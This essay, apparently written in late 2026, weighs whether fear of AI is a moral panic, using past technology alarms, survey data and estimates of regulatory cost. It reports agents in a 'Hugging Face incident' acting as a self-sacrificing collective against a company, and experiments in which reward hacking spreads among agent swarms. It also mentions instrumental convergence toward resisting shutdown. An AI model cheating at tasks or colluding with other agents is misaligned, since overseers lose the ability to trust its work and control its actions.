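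Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many of the researchers evidently had no settled estimate and were responding to how vivid the question was. The survey also took place in October 2023, well before any company had agents like those in the Hugging Face incident.

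Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), offers a clue to why they differ. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least tended to know least about such ideas. Advocates can take this to mean that knowledge makes people worry, but it could equally be that worried people read more about safety.

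AI experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is. When Pew surveyed about a thousand of them in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of American adults. But a researcher can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think there is a one in twenty chance that it ends in disaster.

### Volatility

A moral panic should rise suddenly and fade quickly. The British alarm about mugging in the early 1970s, a standard case, lasted 13 months in its first form, according to Critcher.

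Attention to AI rose suddenly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's first post drew 172 million views, and Mok records another 42.7 million for Evan Hubinger's reply. Public opinion changed much less. In March, 55% of the people Quinnipiac surveyed by phone expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, the figure was 53%.

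That question is about daily life, so it might miss a new fear of catastrophe. YouGov did describe concerns as "rising quickly" that month, but the worry was not new. In May, when few people had heard of rogue agents, 71% of Americans had already told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. The 64% in AP-NORC's September poll may not reflect a real fall, because pollsters with different panels and methods can easily differ by seven points.

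Pew's figures show concern growing over five years, which is slow for a panic. A critic could answer that this growth reflects ordinary unease, and that there were also short panics about extinction in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. Pollsters could test that by repeating a question about human survival every few months to see whether the fear subsides, but by December too little time had passed to tell.

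### How to recognise disproportion

Goode lists several clues that an alarm is out of proportion: horror stories turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, politicians propose to suspend constitutional guarantees, activists attach their own causes to the alarm, and writers use words such as "plague", "terrifying" and "unprecedented".

The first clue is the most useful because it concerns facts. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a paper reporting that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the story spread across the United States. A careful refutation in 1971 received far less attention. By contrast, both sides accept that the Hugging Face incident, the central story in the alarm of September 2026, happened, but they disagree about what it means.

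METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Amodei cites its report when he writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If Sharp is right that the agents' behaviour was not emergent, something in how OpenAI trained them or set up the task caused it. That would make the incident easier to explain but not much more reassuring, because OpenAI didn't mean it to happen.

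Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) suggests that part of what went wrong in the incident at one company is common. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Vaid ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six frontier models, and registered the plans in advance so that nobody could choose the hypotheses after seeing the results.

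Some of these agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's agents cheated at tasks, which is far less serious than attacking a company, but the result is still relevant to Amodei's warning about swarms. Agents that seem honest when a developer tests them one at a time may behave quite differently when thousands of them work together. The result also gives less reason to hope that catching one bad agent will be enough.

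The incident and the experiments are both evidence about how AI systems behave, but the sceptics have better evidence on the separate question of how much damage those systems could do.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer security is the first field in which events have tested safety advocates' predictions. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on digital threats, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

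The fact that these attacks are preventable counts against the claim that AI has made ordinary defences useless. But they can still do damage, because many organisations neglect good security practice, and an attacker who can test every way in with little effort will find the ones left unprotected. Most of the harm from road accidents is also preventable, yet it still happens.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, were a sharper test. Security researchers had found two critical flaws with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but news of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before websites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily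 limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A sceptic can fairly say that the worst predictions had failed. But five days is a short time, and intrusions can go undetected. The alarm may also have helped prevent a disaster by frightening administrators into installing the fixes at once, so the lack of reported mass attacks can't show whether their fear was excessive.

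Neither episode involved an AI system escaping human control. Both are examples of misuse, and the modest damage recorded from misuse is weak evidence about whether a future swarm could do what Amodei fears.

### Proportionate to what?

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that the alarm about mugging was a moral panic because the official reaction was out of all proportion to the threat. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington objected in *Mugging as a moral panic* (1986) that nobody could distinguish a panic from a sober reaction without an agreed measure of the threat.

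Part of Waddington's complaint was statistical. He thought Hall and colleagues had confused the rate of increase in crime with the size of the increase when they used official figures to argue that the crime problem was not getting dramatically worse. If an offence rises from 100 cases a year to 150 and then to 210, the rate of increase falls from 50% to 40%, but the number of additional cases rises from 50 to 60. Growth can therefore be accurately described as slowing or accelerating, depending on which measure is used.

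With AI the difficulty is much worse, because the threat is mostly in the future. Amodei suggested that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Take $300 billion as an example, and suppose that a government spends $3 billion on preventing it:

| Chance of the attack without the spending | Expected loss | Spending as a share of the expected loss |
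|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $30 billion | One tenth |
| 1 in 100 | $3 billion | Equal to it |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | Ten times |

Even if the spending were certain to prevent the attack, the same programme would be a bargain in the first row and a gross overreaction in the last. Informed people hold views across this whole range, and there is no record of past attacks by AI swarms from which to judge who is right.

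Goode argues that critics of the concept of moral panic can't claim both that nobody can measure alarm against danger and that the alarm was a rational response to the danger. "Logically, you cannot have it both ways," he writes. The same rule applies to both sides of the AI dispute. A sceptic who says that estimates of extinction risk have no scientific basis can't also call the fear exaggerated, and an advocate who says the probability is unknowable can't also call the alarm proportionate.

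Goode addresses this problem by comparing dangers with each other. In the 1960s, alcohol caused delusions and accidents much as LSD was said to, and it could also harm unborn children, yet it provoked far less outrage. On this test, fear of rogue AI looks far out of proportion, because the Hugging Face incident injured nobody and alcohol kills people every day.

But that comparison counts only harm that has already happened. No one has ever died in a nuclear war between the great powers, yet few people would call it a moral panic to worry about one. For a danger of this kind, the comparison also has to include harm that might happen, and the probability of that harm is unknown.

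Garland also notes that sociologists very seldom call an alarm a moral panic when they share the moral concern behind it. The label can therefore reveal as much about the person using it as about the fear. Politicians and investors are unlikely to use it more carefully than sociologists do.

### Panics about people and alarms about risks

The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar made a more radical objection in 2001. He argued that much modern anxiety concerns technological and environmental risks, such as nuclear power, and that these alarms work differently from panics about deviant groups. Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007) sets out the differences as Ungar saw them.

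In a moral panic, people blame a folk devil, but in an alarm about risk, blame passes from one institution to another, which Ungar called "roulette dynamics", and often ends up on the routine practices of some faceless organisation. Powerful people usually define the problem in a moral panic, whereas less powerful people tend to raise alarms about risk and accuse powerful groups. Alarms about risk also depend on difficult scientific questions, with conflicting claims that nobody can resolve. Ungar concluded that it makes little sense to call these alarms disproportionate, because they concern a future that nobody can check.

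AI fits much of this. After the Hugging Face incident, people could blame the agents, OpenAI, the race between companies, or a government that had declined to regulate any of them. The scientific questions are as hard as any Ungar had in mind. The alarm doesn't come only from below, since AI developers raise much of it. But they are warning about themselves and their competitors, whereas the accusers in Cohen's cases didn't belong to the groups they accused.

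Ungar's conclusion is too convenient for advocates, though. If no fear about the future could be disproportionate, we couldn't criticize even someone who expected a chatbot to destroy the world next week. People can check some claims about the future, including whether a mechanism is possible and whether a dated prediction, such as Amodei's about the swarm, comes true.

Cavanagh also doubts that the two kinds of alarm can be separated. She studied British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000, when newspapers warned of paedophiles in chatrooms. The paedophile was an obvious folk devil, but the stories also blamed internet service providers and governments for failing to stop him. She sees panic and risk as two ways of presenting the same anxiety. The AI debate has a similar mixture. One article may warn of a hazard in how companies train their models, and the next may be about a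 few arrogant billionaires in San Francisco. The second is closer to a moral panic, even if the underlying hazard is the same.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics also consider the fear out of proportion because talk of extinction, which they see as speculative, distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, describe three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate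 harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

So new fears don't seem to displace people's old ones. But the experiments measured only what individuals said after reading a few headlines. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time and space. The result removes one reason for calling the fear of extinction harmful, but it doesn't show whether that fear is justified.

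Of the five criteria for a moral panic, the fear of AI clearly meets concern. It only partly meets hostility, because the anger has several targets, and consensus, because the public broadly wants slower development but leaders and experts are deeply divided. Volatility can't be judged until the fear has had time to fade or persist. Disproportionality can't be settled for loss of control, because nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Some narrower claims can be checked. It is an exaggeration to call the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 unprecedented in kind, and AI agents do sometimes act in ways that nobody told them to.

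## What earlier technology alarms show

Since nobody can reliably estimate the chance of losing control of AI, many people judge the fear by how earlier fears turned out. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as predicted ends of civilisation, with AI as the latest. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

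Scott Alexander objects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that one mistaken fear proves almost nothing, because everyone already knew that some fears are mistaken. The same logic, he writes, would make AI a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. Citing many past panics is better, but he thinks it works only if panics are more common than ignored dangers. He admits that his own side makes a similar mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superintelligence is possible.

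### Fears that proved empty

In the early 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books were turning American children into delinquents. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* describes how he found perversion in Wonder Woman's lasso and homosexuality in Batman's friendship with Robin. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in 1954, and publishers adopted a Comics Code to censor themselves. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the hearings devastated an enormous industry. Almost sixty years later, Carol Tilley went through Wertham's private papers and found that he had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other causes of their behaviour.

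Wertham was a qualified doctor with case studies, so in 1954 his warning may have looked sounder than many true ones.

The alarm over violent video games was similar. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) uses violent media as a case study of appeals to fear. California banned the sale of violent games to children in 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011, finding that the research showed at most a correlation between such games and small effects on aggression. By then, arrests of young Americans for violent crime had fallen by about half since the mid-1990s, while games had become more popular and more realistic. The games may still affect some children slightly, but the large increase in violence that people feared did not happen.

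A warning can also be right that a technology is dangerous but wrong about how. ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!* admits that its author's own 1994 guide to children's safety online stressed risks that proved rare. The guide didn't mention cyberbullying or obsessive use.

### Warnings that people ignored

In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking. Manufacturers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the following May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. The industry replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, most of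 which the industry then funded.

American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s. By then, researchers were finding that even small amounts of lead could damage children's intelligence. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Henderson could not prove his case in 1925. A regulator who followed Thierer's rule and waited for a compelling case that serious harm would result might therefore have made the same mistake.

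A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Britain limited the dust in factories from 1931 but did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The cancers it causes usually take decades to appear, so people who waited for deaths before acting exposed more workers who would die much later.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes of case studies on early warnings, and includes a chapter on leaded petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee. The first volume, from 2001, drew twelve lessons from 14 case studies by outside experts, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Slides from CHE (2013) list the questions that contributors had to answer about each case, including when the first plausible warning came, what people did about it, and what the advantages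 and disadvantages of acting were. This is a good way to learn why people ignore sound warnings, but not how many warnings are sound, because the first volume included only cases where people had failed to act on an early warning.

### Dangers that people averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed the damage yet. The United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, although scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole. The governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved, and the ozone layer is slowly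 recovering.

The year 2000 computer fault was easier to check. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the worse failures was at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

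Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few problems. Some of the money was probably wasted, although those countries also benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. But programmers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

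Nuclear weapons may belong in this group too. RealClearWorld cites them as a technology that could end civilisation and that governments managed without panicking, through civilian oversight and treaties. If that is right, the absence of nuclear war is no evidence that fearing it was silly.

### Precaution that did harm

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident deepened public fear of nuclear power, and American utilities ordered no new plants for decades. Germany began closing working reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, while still burning coal. For the same amount of electricity, coal kills far more people than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution.

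Fear doesn't fully explain the halt in American nuclear construction. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second *Late lessons* volume, reports that utilities had delayed 57 of 191 nuclear projects by September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. By November 1975 they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner also mention the unsolved problem of radioactive waste, and conclude that the halt was not simply an overreaction. But they compare nuclear power with coal only on price and leave out coal's death toll, which is the main reason to think the halt did harm.

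Resistance to genetically modified crops did more direct harm. In 2002, when more than two million Zambians were short of food, their president refused American aid that included modified maize, which he called poison. Americans had been eating the same maize for years. His government also feared that modified seed would spread and that Zambia would lose its exports to Europe.

Golden rice is a less clear-cut case. Scientists announced in 2000 that they had engineered rice to produce a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Opponents caused some of the delay, but early versions also contained too little of the nutrient, and breeding good varieties took years. In both cases, the victims were people the precaution was supposed to protect, which fits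 Cass Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

### How many alarms were false?

For the first *Late lessons* volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. More than a quarter came at least partly from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a collection by ACSH, an American group that campaigns against such scares.

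Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk didn't exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at those by national agencies, and finally at research journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
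| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

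The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976, a dozen soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

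Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what people knew and what was at stake. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, and the committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. Stockpiling would have avoided the injuries, at the risk of responding too late.

The figure of four false alarms is probably too low. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was the original version of the study. Cox (2007) objected in a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, that the study's criteria could label even a nonexistent risk "real". For example, he said the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The list of real risks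 includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the American food regulator has long considered safe.

The standard for declaring something harmless was also very hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

The list also isn't a random sample. It contains only rules that someone had criticised, so dividing four by 88 doesn't give the rate at which precaution goes wrong. And because the study was about regulation, it excluded alarms that did harm without leading to any. The MMR vaccine scare would belong in a study of moral panics, because frightened British parents stopped having their children vaccinated even though no government had banned the vaccine.

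Allan Mazur's book, reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, offers a better sample for this purpose. Mazur took 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in 1977. Lawless did not follow strict criteria, but he chose his cases before decades of further research had settled many of them. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

True warnings came more often from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. Hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest. If the same pattern holds for AI, the breathless tone that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat as a sign of technopanic is poor evidence for or against a warning. Its origin in research would be a better clue, which would favour Sumer Vaid's experiments on cheating agents over Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

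### What collections of alarms leave out

Pessimists Archive, which a16z relies on, leaves out most of the warnings that proved sound, and the first *Late lessons* volume leaves out the false alarms. Someone who reads only one of them could become far too sure whether the next warning is sound.

Every collection of past alarms also leaves out any correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it. The failure of all past extinction predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though smaller disasters and near misses can still show how dangerous a technology is.

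The other bias is that a warning looks false afterwards if people acted on it in time to prevent the disaster. Suppose that 40 out of 100 alarms concern real dangers, and that people prevent 30 of those. Ten disasters follow, so someone who judges the alarms by the disasters will count 90 as false, although only 60 were. This has happened to warnings about the ozone layer, which are on Hansen and Tickner's list because critics were calling them a false alarm by 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

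An advocate can abuse this argument by claiming credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. To justify the claim, the advocate has to identify what people did to prevent the disaster and explain what would have happened otherwise. Chemists can do this for the ozone layer, and programmers can for the Y2K bug.

### The record on AI itself

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

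OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2 doesn't explain why there was so little misuse, because little happened after the full release either. The fear was wrong as a prediction about GPT-2. It was also a modest fear, about spam and deception, and the precaution meant that the public waited nine months for the full version of a weak model. OpenAI used the time to look for evidence and then changed its mind. People have since used more capable models for all the purposes OpenAI worried about, so it was right about the kinds of misuse but far too early.

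Many people expected deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) to deceive huge numbers of voters in 2024, when dozens of countries held elections. An early case seemed to confirm this. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary in January, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

The predicted flood of AI election misinformation did not come. Meta reported in December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta's figure covers only what its fact-checkers caught, and nobody measured every effect on voters.

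Predictions about jobs have a similar record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within about five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, uses Hinton's later admission of error to cast doubt on warnings about AI. It is fair to hold a bad forecast against a forecaster, but Hinton's mistake was partly to assume that AI that could read scans would replace radiologists, whose work also includes a good deal else.

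Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with AI by underestimating its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

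| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
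| More than 1,000 AI researchers, median: AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd also scored himself and admits he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Even "AI 2027", which many readers considered wildly aggressive, was fairly close, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

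"Almost everyone" is too strong for 2025, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%, and that most other median forecasts were reasonably close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

None of these was a forecast of harm. The probability that a dangerous ability leads to a disaster is

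P(disaster) = P(ability) × P(disaster, given the ability).

Suppose someone in 2024 gave AI a 20% chance of reaching some dangerous ability by 2027, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it did. Their estimate of the chance of disaster by this route would have been 0.2%. If the ability arrives early, that estimate rises fivefold, to 1%. The surprise therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't change how likely the ability is to cause a disaster once it exists. Todd notes that most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't.

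So far, people have tended to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much damage it will cause. Sceptics who dismissed warnings because they thought AI would never become so capable have often been wrong, as have advocates who assumed that harm would quickly follow from capability. Past models were less able to act on their own, so the little damage they did is a limited guide to what more capable agents might do.

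### How much a base rate can settle

A base rate is the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way, and people often start from one when they know little about a particular case. For technology alarms, the base rate depends almost entirely on which alarms they count.

| Alarms counted | Number | Proved real |
|---|---|---|
| First volume of *Late lessons* | 14 | 100% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false alarms only | 32 | 88% |
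| Mazur's sample | 31 | 58% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false alarms, plus the undecided cases, counted as harmless | 64 | 44% |
| A collection of alarms chosen because they now look silly | Any | About 0% |

Mazur's 58% is the most defensible of these figures, because the outcomes had the least influence on which cases he chose. But his alarms were about health hazards, most of which had little in common with AI. What people expect from the alarm over AI depends largely on which earlier alarm they compare it with. Someone who sees a chatbot as a new medium will compare it with comic books and expect the fear to fade, while someone who sees a swarm of agents as an industrial hazard will compare it with leaded petrol and expect the warnings to prove right.

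A danger can also be real but much smaller than people feared. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because an American government study in 1996 found that it had damaged sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitudes. The same study found no known damage to most forests. Even if 58% of alarms were real, we would not know how many were in proportion to the danger, which is what the charge of moral panic is about.

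The record of earlier alarms doesn't justify dismissing a new warning because people always panic about technology, or accepting it because people ignored the warnings about lead. Judging a new warning requires examining the danger directly, as programmers did when they set computer clocks forward to test for the Y2K bug. Researchers can do much the same with today's AI agents by giving them opportunities to misbehave under controlled conditions. For systems that don't exist yet, researchers have to rely on experiments with weaker models and on arguments about how far the results will carry over.

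## How much does regulation slow AI developers?

Some AI rules already exist, so the cost of regulation should be easier to estimate than the danger from future AI, which may be impossible to measure. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which he thought far too little to decide the race.

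The essay was online by 26 November 2025, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released a reading of it on 2 December. California had passed its safety law by then, but New York's governor had not yet signed her state's bill. Colorado has since repealed the law that Alexander used as his main example of costly regulation.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines frontier developers as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

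These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and address catastrophic risks, and how they protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without human supervision or escaped control.

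A large developer has to follow its own framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, with a few stricter terms.

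| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Fees | None | A share of what it costs the state to run the law |
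| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither law makes a developer wait for the government to approve a model. A developer can publish the risk summary on the same day it releases the model. New York does forbid large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models.

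The laws don't set a safety test that models must pass either. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. Alexander also thought these laws would require companies to publish their "model spec", a document on how their models should behave. SB 53 doesn't require this, so it is a little less burdensome than he assumed.

### Alexander's arithmetic

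Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two non-profits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

Alexander then asked some AI company employees whether that seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added "maybe another 1%" for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected advocates to ask for next. Illinois has since passed a safety law that requires an independent audit every year, according to a Taiwanese report on American AI laws by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

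Alexander took the United States to have ten times as much computing power as China. If a company has a fixed budget and regulation raises the cost of training by a fraction b, it can afford 1/(1 + b) times as much computing as before. The American advantage becomes

10 / (1 + b).

With b at 2%, the advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, which don't all favour the same side:

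- **China pays nothing.** Chinese developers have to comply with rules of their own, so this exaggerates the American loss.
- **The budget is fixed.** A company that raised another 2% from investors would lose no computing power at all.
- **Companies would not do the work anyway.** In passing SB 53, California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Only the extra work is a cost of the law.
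- **Training is extremely expensive.** If a model cost $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing would be 2.5% of the total. Multiplying by ten for complexity, staff and delay, as Alexander did, would give 25%, and the advantage would fall to 8.
- **A country's total computing power determines how good its best model is.** One company rarely has the use of a whole country's chips, and better methods can make up for fewer of them.

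The fourth assumption is the weakest. Alexander's percentage is small partly because he divided by an enormous number, so it doesn't apply to a developer that builds a powerful model cheaply.

He considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. A burden of 10% would leave an advantage of about 9.1. He also imagined ten such burdens at once, which could "tip close races". If they compounded, they would multiply the cost of training by about 2.6 and reduce the advantage to 3.9. He answered that someone worried about losses on that scale should worry more about export controls, because he had seen an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about 2.

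### From money to months

When politicians argue about the lead, they usually mean a lead in time. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing as worth one to two years. If developers increase their computing at a steady percentage rate, a regulatory burden b reduces that lead by a fraction log₁₀(1 + b). A 2% burden reduces it by 0.9%, or about three days of a one-year lead.

A delay shortens the lead by the same amount of time. The table converts the delay back into computing power for comparison. Where it gives a range, the first figure assumes that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one year, and the second assumes that it is worth two.

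| Burden | Computing advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of training costs | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% of training costs | 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| One month's delay | 8.3 to 9.1 | 1 month |
| Three months' delay | 5.6 to 7.5 | 3 months |
| Six months' delay | 3.2 to 5.6 | 6 months |

A month of delay therefore shortens the lead at least as much as a 10% rise in the cost of training does. The lead may also be shorter than Alexander thought. In May 2026 Anthropic said only that it was "at least several months". If it was six months, a six-month delay would eliminate it, while the 2% burden would still shorten it by less than 1%.

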